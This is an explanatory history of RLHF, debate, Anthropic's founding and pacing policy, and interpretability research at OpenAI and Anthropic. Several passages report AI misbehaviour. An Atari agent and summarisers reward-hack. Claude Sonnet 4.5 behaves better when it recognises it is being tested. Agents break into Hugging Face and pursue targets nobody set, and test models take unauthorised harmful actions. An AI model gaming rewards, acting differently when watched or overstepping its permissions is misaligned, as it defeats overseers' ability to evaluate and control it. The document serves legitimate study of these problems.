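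When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning instead of throughout training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. It scored well on a reward model that had captured only part of the game. This is a case of reward hacking, one of the problems discussed in the 2016 paper. Learned rewards can be hacked just as handwritten ones can, so people need to keep checking the agent as it changes.

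### Schulman's algorithm

Christiano and colleagues trained the robots on the predicted reward using trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and others had published in 2015. They used a different method for Atari. A month after their paper, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the algorithm that the later work on language models would use.

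In reinforcement learning, an agent tries some actions, finds out which did better than expected, and makes those more likely. A common problem is that changing too much after one batch of experience may ruin what the agent had already learned. TRPO limits each change with a mathematical constraint that is complicated to implement. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a simpler objective that stops giving the agent credit for making an action more or less likely once its probability has changed by more than a set limit, often 20 per cent.

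Because each change stays small, the agent can safely learn from the same batch several times instead of discarding it after one use. Schulman and colleagues found that PPO did better than other algorithms of its type in tests on simulated robots and Atari games, and that it was much simpler to implement than TRPO.

PPO is a general algorithm with no component specific to human judgement or safety. The 2017 experiments had shown that learning from preferences could work without it. But the team that moved on to language models needed an algorithm reliable enough for large networks, and colleagues at OpenAI had already built and tested PPO. Through PPO, Schulman contributed to the method, though he was not an author of the 2017 or 2019 papers on human feedback.

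### From backflips to summaries

Christiano wanted to use language because people express complicated wishes in it. He tried in 2017 with Alec Radford, a colleague who also worked on PPO, but they used an older type of language model and the results weren't promising enough to continue. The team succeeded two years later with GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Amodei, Christiano and Irving co-wrote the paper.

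People now compared pieces of text, choosing the best of four instead of the better of two. The reward model used the same formula, extended to four terms in the denominator. PPO then trained GPT-2 to write text that scored well.

The team added a safeguard. A language model that cares only about the predicted reward can drift into gibberish that happens to score highly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore reduced the reward whenever the new model moved away from the original one. If *r* is the predicted reward for a text, the model received

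*R* = *r* − β log(π/ρ)

where π is the probability that the new model gives to the text, ρ is the probability that the original gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made some text 20 times as likely as before. The penalty is 0.1 × ln(20), or about 0.3, so the new model should favour that text only if people like it enough to make up the difference.

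The method needed very little data for simple changes of style. Judges preferred text from a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model's text 88 per cent of the time when the aim was a positive tone, and 86 per cent when it was vivid physical description.

Summarising was harder. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the models copied whole sentences from the article or post and skipped irrelevant opening remarks. The researchers called them "smart copiers". Judges preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but for news articles they did not prefer them to the article's first three sentences. Judges had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, so copying was an easy way to be accurate. Some judges may also have checked for copied sentences because that was quicker than checking the facts.

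This looks a lot like reward hacking with a person in the loop. When picking the best of four texts, the authors agreed with one another only about 60 per cent of the time. They agreed with the hired judges on summaries of Reddit posts 46 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They warned that when the same judges are used for both training and marking, the results show that a model has learned to please those judges, which may not be what anyone wanted.

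The team's next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), improved the process. The researchers first trained a model on existing summaries of Reddit posts. They then collected people's choices between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on those choices, and used PPO to improve the summariser, repeating the cycle as needed. People preferred the resulting summaries to those written by Reddit users and to those of much larger models trained only on examples. Christiano later said that the method by then seemed ready for production.

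### Helping the judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way for people to judge AI answers that they may be unable to check themselves. A person can tell whether a robot has landed on its feet, and can check a short summary with some effort, but a long legal argument or a complicated program may be too hard for any judge OpenAI could hire to assess. Under the proposal, two AI systems would argue for different answers, and a person would decide which had been more truthful and useful. The three researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that the judge could reach the right answer without being able to find it alone.

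Their experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a simple program as the judge. The judge saw only six pixels of each image. Two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing those pixels, one to support the true digit and the other to support a false one. The judge's accuracy was 59 per cent with randomly chosen pixels and 89 per cent with pixels chosen by the debaters. This is encouraging, but the debaters could not misreport a pixel, whereas debaters who argue in words can make false claims.

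Christiano saw RLHF mainly as a first step towards methods of this kind, because any scheme for helping a judge would still require training a system on a small number of expensive judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought even this basic step was impractical, so they had little interest in the harder problems beyond it.

### What the research took from OpenAI

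A university laboratory could easily have afforded the 2017 work. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. OpenAI contributed mostly salaries and colleagues, and Christiano's co-authors included researchers at DeepMind, so the work did not depend on one company's machines.

For the language experiments, by contrast, the team needed a capable language model. It built its own systems for training one with feedback while colleagues were still developing GPT-2. Each PPO run used two million practice texts, and the team paid Scale AI to supply the judges. The code that Ziegler and colleagues released worked only with a version of GPT-2 about one-sixth the size of the one in their main experiments. By 2019, then, there was a good reason to do this research inside a company that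 trained large models, which had not been the case two years earlier.

OpenAI also benefited from this work. A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions, while one trained on people's choices is much more likely to answer it. Some members of Christiano's team began applying the summarisation method to OpenAI's products, and Ryan Lowe came to lead a separate team for that purpose. The same approach later helped turn GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, into a model that followed instructions, and then helped train ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022.

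This safety method was meant from the start to get a system to do what people want. Customers pay for the same thing, so commercial use did not divert the method from its original aim.

### Did RLHF do more harm than good?

Some people who worry about AI risk think that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models, and that ChatGPT then drew in money and set off a race between Google and Microsoft, leaving less time to solve the harder safety problems. Training a model to look good to human judges may also hide its faults instead of removing them, which gives its developers false confidence.

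In a reply published in early 2023, Christiano argued that RLHF had mattered much less to ChatGPT's success than critics supposed. He said that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked nearly as well, and that the public was mostly reacting to a free, convenient product and to several years of progress it had not noticed. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He also thought that deliberately leaving AI hard to use would only hide its abilities for a while and lead to a more sudden jump later.

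He replied to the concern about hidden faults that developers would always find some quick way to fix embarrassing behaviour, with or without RLHF. He said researchers could still train models without RLHF for comparison, and that they needed systems that had learned to satisfy a human judge to study how such systems might come to fool a judge.

One critic responded that ChatGPT alone had caused roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and estimated that it had brought advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated that the release had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Both more or less admitted they were guessing. The critic also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023 and was thought to have been trained without RLHF. But this was speculation, and others in the discussion blamed poor training data.

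Much of the disagreement depends on what would have happened otherwise. Christiano said that somebody would certainly have developed RLHF once it became profitable, citing Schulman as an example. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, wanted to make useful things, and led the team that Christiano believed had built ChatGPT. The critic objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if colleagues had argued that it would speed up commercial AI.

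Christiano seems to be right that RLHF would have been developed anyway. The idea of learning from human choices was older than OpenAI, and DeepMind's researchers already knew how to do it. That weakens both the charge that he and Amodei did great harm and the claim that they did great good, since any harm or benefit would have come a little later without them. Going first could still give them a head start on the harder problems.

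Christiano conceded that this head start had been disappointing. Most of the follow-up work he had planned did not work well with the models then available. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and now thought he had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. He acknowledged that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches better suited to small models, and he considered this the most compelling argument that the work had achieved little. He thought critics who alleged actual harm had a better case against safety-minded people helping to train large language models at all, which several of his colleagues at OpenAI, including Amodei, had also done.

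## Amodei's departure from OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, along with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues. They were worried about safety, which is the usual explanation for their departure, but they had also been fighting with OpenAI's other leaders for years over power, credit and trust. Seven of them founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make the industry safer by building some of the most powerful AI itself. In September 2026 Amodei called on the AI industry, including Anthropic, to slow down.

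### Years of quarrels at OpenAI

The fullest account of Amodei's departure from OpenAI is a 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which To Vima republished. They interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and people close to the leaders, but mostly don't say who told them what. Many of these people probably have a stake in one of the companies.

Amodei's conflicts at OpenAI began in 2017, when Musk, then its main donor, asked Brockman and Sutskever to list what every employee had contributed. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, which Amodei thought needlessly cruel. That autumn, an adviser he had hired suggested that OpenAI could coordinate AI companies and eventually act as a link between them and the US government. Brockman saw in this a way to raise money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security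 Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei considered the idea close to treason and thought about quitting. The dispute was about safety, because it concerned who should control AGI. OpenAI soon dropped the idea.

Musk left in early 2018 and Altman took over. Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Amodei felt that the promises conflicted, though they don't strictly contradict each other, since being able to fire a leader is different from running the laboratory.

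The next fight was over language models. Brockman wanted to work on the GPT project, which Daniela Amodei led with Alec Radford, but Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him off it. Daniela offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. At a staff meeting, Amodei listed reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford didn't want to work with him, which mortified Radford. Altman and Brockman gave in.

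Amodei's standing rose as his team produced GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he felt that others got too much of the credit. He was annoyed when Brockman discussed OpenAI's Charter on a podcast, because Amodei had contributed more to it. In 2018 he was angry to learn that Brockman and Altman had not told him they were meeting Barack Obama. The next year he asked to become vice president of research. Altman agreed, and told the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever and had promised "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

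A few months later Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him. They denied it. Altman said another executive had told him, so Daniela called that executive into the room. The executive knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having said so. By March 2020 Daniela was vice president of safety and policy, according to Fortune (2025). That month Brockman wrote a review accusing her of creating bureaucracy to get her way, and she rebutted it point by point.

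Late that year Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei replied that he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

These conditions suggest that Amodei had not given up on OpenAI as a place to do safety research, and that he might have stayed if he had been given more authority and had not had to work with Brockman. His motive need not have been purely personal, because a safety researcher needs authority to stop a dangerous release. But he seems to have wanted control more generally as well as control over safety, and the two are hard to tell apart.

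### Where the accounts conflict

Sworn testimony supports the claim that Amodei cared about safety long before he had a rival company to promote. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Achiam had told Musk at a meeting that Musk's hurried plan for AGI was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Amodei and another colleague, David Luan, later gave Achiam a trophy of a golden jackass, engraved with advice to never stop being a jackass for safety.

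Brockman says that in early 2016 he argued with Amodei and Karnofsky about whether to tell all Americans what AI was about to do. Amodei preferred to tell the government first on sensitive points, such as how fast AI was developing. Brockman came to see this as a basic difference between OpenAI's philosophy and Anthropic's. Another OpenAI executive, Denise Dresser, was harsher. She wrote in a memo that Anthropic had built its story on fear, restriction and the idea that a small elite should control AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). She was writing about a competitor, and Amodei has since warned the public about AI more loudly than almost anyone. Still, the 2016 argument shows that Amodei's disagreement with Brockman began before they worked together.

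Accounts of Altman's honesty conflict. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman rejected testimony depicting him as dishonest and told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." In the same trial, OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, accused him of sowing chaos and distrust among executives (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Sutskever also came to doubt that Altman should lead the company to AGI. Murati and Sutskever were describing later years, and both have since founded AI companies. Their evidence makes the Amodeis' complaint more believable, but it does not establish what Altman said in that room in 2020.

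Amodei prefers not to argue in public about why he left OpenAI. In remarks published by Business Today (2026), he said he was at peace with the two companies doing things their own ways, and that results would matter more than "any drama about why who left what". He has been much harsher in internal messages to staff, in which he called OpenAI "mendacious" and compared it and other rivals to tobacco companies.

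### The Microsoft deal and GPT-3

OpenAI was also becoming more commercial in these years. In July 2019 it explained that it was taking Microsoft's money because increasingly powerful AI required a lot of capital for computing. It could have built a product to raise the money, but thought "that would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026), so it planned to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and, according to GeekWire, more than $12 billion later. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.

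Hagey and Jin report no quarrel over the Microsoft deal or the release of GPT-3, though Amodei may have disliked some of this. In their account, the disputes about language models were over who would work on them and who would get credit. Amodei had also led the research that OpenAI was now selling.

The best evidence of Amodei's views is a long memo from his last weeks at OpenAI. In it, he distinguished market companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, from public-good companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He considered OpenAI a market company and thought the ideal mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market.

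### Who left and who stayed

Anthropic's seven founders were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and Alec Radford stayed at OpenAI.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has six authors, four of whom were at OpenAI in 2020. Amodei and Olah left to found Anthropic, Christiano left at about the same time to do theoretical research, and Schulman stayed. All four knew OpenAI from the inside, so the facts about it alone cannot have determined their choices.

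### The argument for another AI company

Amodei has explained the theory behind Anthropic many times, most fully in two essays from autumn 2026. The argument has three steps:

1. Researchers must develop and test safety methods on the most capable models, because weaker models don't have the faults that matter most.
2. Such models are very expensive, so whoever trains them needs customers and investors.
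3. A careful company at the frontier can make its rivals more careful, and can help governments to write better rules.

If all three are true, a careful company may do more good by joining the race than by staying out. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company run this way could leave the world in less danger from AI than if nobody had founded it. That standard is demanding, because Anthropic could be more careful than OpenAI and still make matters worse by speeding up everybody else.

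### Does safety research need frontier models?

The early history of RLHF supports the first step, because Christiano's team could not apply RLHF to language, or make much progress on debate, until larger models existed.

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models, he wrote, provide endless insight into how AI goes wrong.

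This creates a difficulty for his own company. If the models of 2023 were like bacteria, Anthropic can't have learned much about the worst dangers by spending its first years building them. He could answer that a company needs to have staff, computers and customers in place before frontier models become worth studying. That is reasonable, but it means Anthropic spent those years preparing for later work, so the research it did then is a weaker excuse for any harm it caused.

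The argument's first step also shows only that researchers need access to a frontier model, which somebody else could build. As far as the founders could have known, nobody was offering outsiders that kind of access in 2021, so building their own model was an understandable choice. The argument weakens as companies give outsiders access, which Anthropic now does.

### What the money costs

The second step is mostly right. OpenAI had tried to be a nonprofit supported by donors and had ended up taking investment from Microsoft. McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, has said that people overestimate how much computing power the company uses. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he estimated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations per training run, and many took far fewer. But besides training runs, a company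 also pays for failed experiments, staff, and the computers that run its models for customers.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose those directors. Anthropic's investors still expect a return. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that before its stock-market listing, Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market for its products and had made a profit for two consecutive quarters. According to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, by late November it was a public company worth $1 trillion and was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it.

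In a 2020 memo, Amodei called for a company only one-quarter oriented toward the market. Outsiders cannot easily measure how market-oriented Anthropic is today, and he now says only that it has always put a "substantial fraction" of its efforts into risk.

### Has Anthropic made its rivals more careful?

Amodei calls the third step the "Race to the Top". He says many people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

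He is the only witness to most of this, but one case happened in public. On 12 September 2026 he promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) includes Altman's almost immediate reply, which committed OpenAI to do the same. In a White House accord that autumn, companies also pledged to work with outside evaluators or auditors. But OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to promise more oversight. Its agents had recently broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, the worst incident in the industry.

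In early 2026 Anthropic argued with the US Defense Department over the use of AI in war, and the government barred it from Pentagon business. Anthropic had risked an important customer for a principle, which counts in its favour. But its rival OpenAI took the contract instead of following its example, and Altman announced that OpenAI would do classified work for the department.

Amodei admits there is a "real tension" in the Race to the Top. The strategy works best for the leading company, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still thinks Anthropic's record justifies it, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead.

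Amodei also insists that the Race to the Top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic and previously at OpenAI, disputed this picture when he resigned in September 2026. He said that staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible. Nolan (2026) reported his statement in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Either Anthropic's staff do not work by Amodei's theory, or the theory is harder to distinguish from such a race in practice than he suggests, because a company that must stay ahead to have influence has to hurry whenever its rivals do.

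### The pledge to stop

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and listed the safeguards each level required. If a model became too capable for the safeguards Anthropic had ready, the company would pause. Anthropic wanted to make this decision before anyone knew how much money a pause would cost.

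By September 2026, Anthropic had dropped its promise to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Gary Marcus also wrote, in *The whole thing was a scam*, that the company had walked back its core safety pledge. Marcus often criticizes Amodei, but in that post he was defending Anthropic because he thought the government had treated it unfairly.

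Amodei's general defence of carrying on is that if careful companies don't build AI, authoritarian states will have it instead. This is a serious argument, but Amodei could have made it just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. China was already building AI then, and so were less careful American companies. By 2026, Anthropic had far more to lose from a pause and its models were far closer to needing one, but the company had written the pledge for those conditions.

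Amodei still says that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders can't check what he believes, though they could in principle have checked whether a promised safeguard existed.

Anthropic still shows some interest in the idea, however. Models being tested at Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised real-world actions that were harmful or potentially harmful, and both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated. Nolan also reported that both were said to be working on more powerful models at the same time.

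### Doubts among the staff

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warned that AI was about to give humanity almost unimaginable power. But he also criticised "doomerism", by which he meant treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and said its loudest voices had demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

In July more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior researchers at Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Coxon resigned on 7 September. Researchers had left OpenAI with similar warnings before, but this time two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what he said.

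Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also said that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that companies continued because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Four days after Coxon's announcement, Joe Benton said he had left an Anthropic safety team "to hold AI companies accountable".

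Anthropic deserves some credit for letting Hubinger and Marks write this and keep their jobs. But their claims are hard to reconcile with Amodei's optimism. In his November essay, he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Hubinger, whose job is to find out what those choices are, doubted that the company was on course to do so.

This disagreement probably matters more than any other for judging Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argued that the company looks very good to somebody who thinks AI safety is difficult but achievable by careful people working well. If the problem is much harder than that, Mowshowitz wrote, "things look rather grim for everyone". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he later complained that Amodei asserts the hopeful view without really arguing for it.

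### The call to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the day after Benton's post and gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown a large group of agents pursuing targets that nobody had given them, and he feared that a more capable group could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. His essay doesn't mention the resignations, and the staff letter and the attack were already weeks old, so it's impossible to say how much his employees influenced him.

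He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He said this pacing did not mean halting training. His plan had three parts: evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. In November he added principles for a law, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

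Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine and agreed that a commercial race was dangerous, but he objected to letting the company winning that race set the pace for everyone. A slowdown agreed among the leaders could protect their lead, as Amodei more or less acknowledged when he said that pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Amodei's November proposals for legislation partly address this objection because a government would enforce the rules, though he would have helped to write them.

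In September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, in which each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). In October a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, also started work (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Сизов (2026) gives the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

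These terms are much better than outside researchers usually get. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before METR's team started that the arrangement could not work. METR was too small, and by its own account some of its staff had close social ties to employees of AI companies. Above all, Anthropic could withdraw the access at any time. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal backing and cannot order Anthropic to do anything. It can embarrass the company, which matters because Anthropic markets itself as the responsible one.

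Anthropic has not obviously slowed down since. In November the Associated Press reported that, according to one group, the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, ABC News, 2026). A month later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published previously secret figures for the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had released his company's figures first. He proposed that each company promise not to go below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

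Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic had not released, from August, September and November. The November model was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the best model the company was selling. Anthropic was still moving quickly two months after Amodei asked everyone to slow down, though he had never promised to stop training.

Kaplan supported the idea of shared limits but warned that basing them on loss has drawbacks. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore keep to a limit on loss while its models continued to improve.

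## Olah's interpretability research at OpenAI and Anthropic

Olah was already working on interpretability when he and Amodei led "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", although it was not one of the paper's five problems. He has worked on it ever since, at three companies, so his career is a fairly good guide to what each company added to the research.

### Reading single neurons at OpenAI

At OpenAI, Olah led his own group, the Clarity team. Its main project, Circuits, rested on the claim that a person can work out what a single neuron in a trained network detects, then use the connections between neurons to work out how the network builds complicated ideas out of simple ones. A circuit is a small group of neurons and the connections between them. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalled that the conventional wisdom for decades had been that nobody could understand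 networks this way.

The team worked mostly on InceptionV1, a publicly available image classifier that Google researchers had built in 2014. One of its neurons responds to cars. The team established this by generating pictures that excited the neuron, as in DeepDream, and by looking at the photographs that excited it most. They then examined its connections to the previous layer. Three important ones come from neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels, and each connection has a separate strength for each position in the picture. Windows near the top of the area that the car neuron covers raise its response, and windows near the bottom lower it. Wheels have the opposite effect. The team could tell from these strengths that the network had learned that cars have windows above and wheels below.

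In 2019, Olah and his colleague Nick Cammarata found that in the next layer the network spread the car signal over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs, instead of passing it to another car neuron. They concluded that the network had run short of neurons and was storing the car signal in the dog neurons, where later layers could recover it. They called this superposition and published the example with four colleagues in *Zoom In* (2020). It was the only such circuit they showed, and in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) Cammarata recalls never seeing another. A great deal of later research started from this example.

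The team also studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects pictures with text. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, some of its neurons responded to the same concept in several forms, such as a photograph of Spider-Man, a drawing of him, or his written name.

Olah published the Circuits work in Distill as a series that included comments from other researchers. This was close to the open way of working he had left Google to try. OpenAI mainly paid salaries. Because InceptionV1 was an old public model, a willing university could have supported most of the research on it.

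### The move to Anthropic

Olah left OpenAI with Amodei's group and helped found Anthropic, but he seems never to have explained the move in public as fully as he explained leaving Google. In his Vatican speech, which Anthropic published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (2026), he said he had chosen this work out of "a desire to help things go well for humankind", a reason that could apply to working at either company.

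Olah's research doesn't provide an obvious reason for his move from OpenAI to Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), he explained why he thought it necessary to work with the largest models. A few months earlier, that would have been a reason to stay, since OpenAI had GPT-3 and Anthropic had no models. He also could have continued his research at OpenAI, where Cammarata stayed and started another interpretability project.

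Friendship and trust probably mattered more, since Olah had already worked with Amodei at two companies. As a founder, he could also expect more say over how much of the company's budget went to interpretability than he had had at Google or OpenAI. Money is a weak explanation. Jay reports that Olah's fortune passed $20 billion for a time after Anthropic's stock-market listing, but nobody could have counted on that in 2021.

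### Why the work came to need a company

At Anthropic, Olah moved from image models to language models, whose neurons seemed much harder to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated how easily a person could interpret the neurons of a very small language model, on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any guess about it. Cammarata's project at OpenAI that year found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Superposition seemed to explain both results. If each neuron carried a mixture of unrelated concepts, researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could interpret anything.

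Anthropic's tool for this was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the inside of the first. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model. At one chosen point inside it, they record the list of numbers that the model computes for each word or piece of a word. This list is called an activation.
2. The autoencoder converts each activation into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero.
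3. It then tries to rebuild the activation from the few features that are not zero. Each feature stands for a fixed direction, meaning a fixed pattern of numbers.
4. Training improves the rebuilding while penalising the use of features.
5. A person, or another AI model, reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name.

In its basic form, training reduces

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f<sub>i</sub>*

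where *x* is the activation, *x̂* is the rebuilt version, *f<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of feature *i* (never below zero), and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a model has only two neurons but stores three concepts, as the directions (1, 0) for bridges, (−0.5, 0.87) for dogs and (−0.5, −0.87) for taxes. The activation (2, 0) could mean bridges at strength 2. It could also mean bridges at 3, dogs at 1 and taxes at 1, because dogs and taxes together cancel 1 of the 3 for bridges. Both readings reproduce the activation exactly, but the strengths add up to 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, in which only the bridges concept is active.

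*Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Olah and his colleagues published in May 2024, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers set it to a high value, Claude described itself as the bridge. Others represented abstract concepts such as deception.

The method had considerable limits. About two-thirds of the 34 million features were dead, meaning they never activated on a large sample of text. The autoencoder covered only one point in the middle of the model, and it lacked features for some London boroughs that Claude could evidently name. Anthropic estimated that finding every feature this way would take far more computing power than training Claude had.

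Unlike the work on the car circuit, this research had to be done at a company. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, the numbers that define the model, so nobody outside Anthropic could record its activations. The team also needed enough computers to run Claude over huge amounts of text, and engineers to handle the results.

A list of features doesn't explain how a model reaches an answer, so the team drew attribution graphs, which trace how features in one layer contribute to features in later layers and finally to the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, another commercial model. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which led to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones,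 the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Claude worked in two steps here, because a model that had memorised the answer would not have changed it in that way.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their paper has 27 authors, including Olah, compared with six for *Zoom In*.

### Two companies lower their aims

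Google DeepMind's interpretability team was the first to stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, saying they would work instead on problems with a measurable bearing on safety. They had been disappointed by the field's progress, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders but learned little in the first six months, because they were measuring how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations without knowing how much accuracy anyone needed. They learned more from practical tests, which showed that autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but that simpler methods usually did better when the researchers already knew what they wanted to find.

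Their main example involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0 per cent for misbehaviour on some of Anthropic's safety tests, largely because it could tell that they were tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and calculated the difference between the activations they produced. Subtracting this difference while the model ran made it less likely to treat the situation as a test, and it misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had worked on for years, did no better than this subtraction. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that pursuing near-complete understanding had been useless here.

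Anthropic's researchers still found autoencoders valuable but awkward to use. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of feature activations to interpret, and many concern grammar or the choice of a particular word. In one experiment, averaging the activations over a whole reply helped somewhat. When a model wrongly answered that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged ones included a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles.

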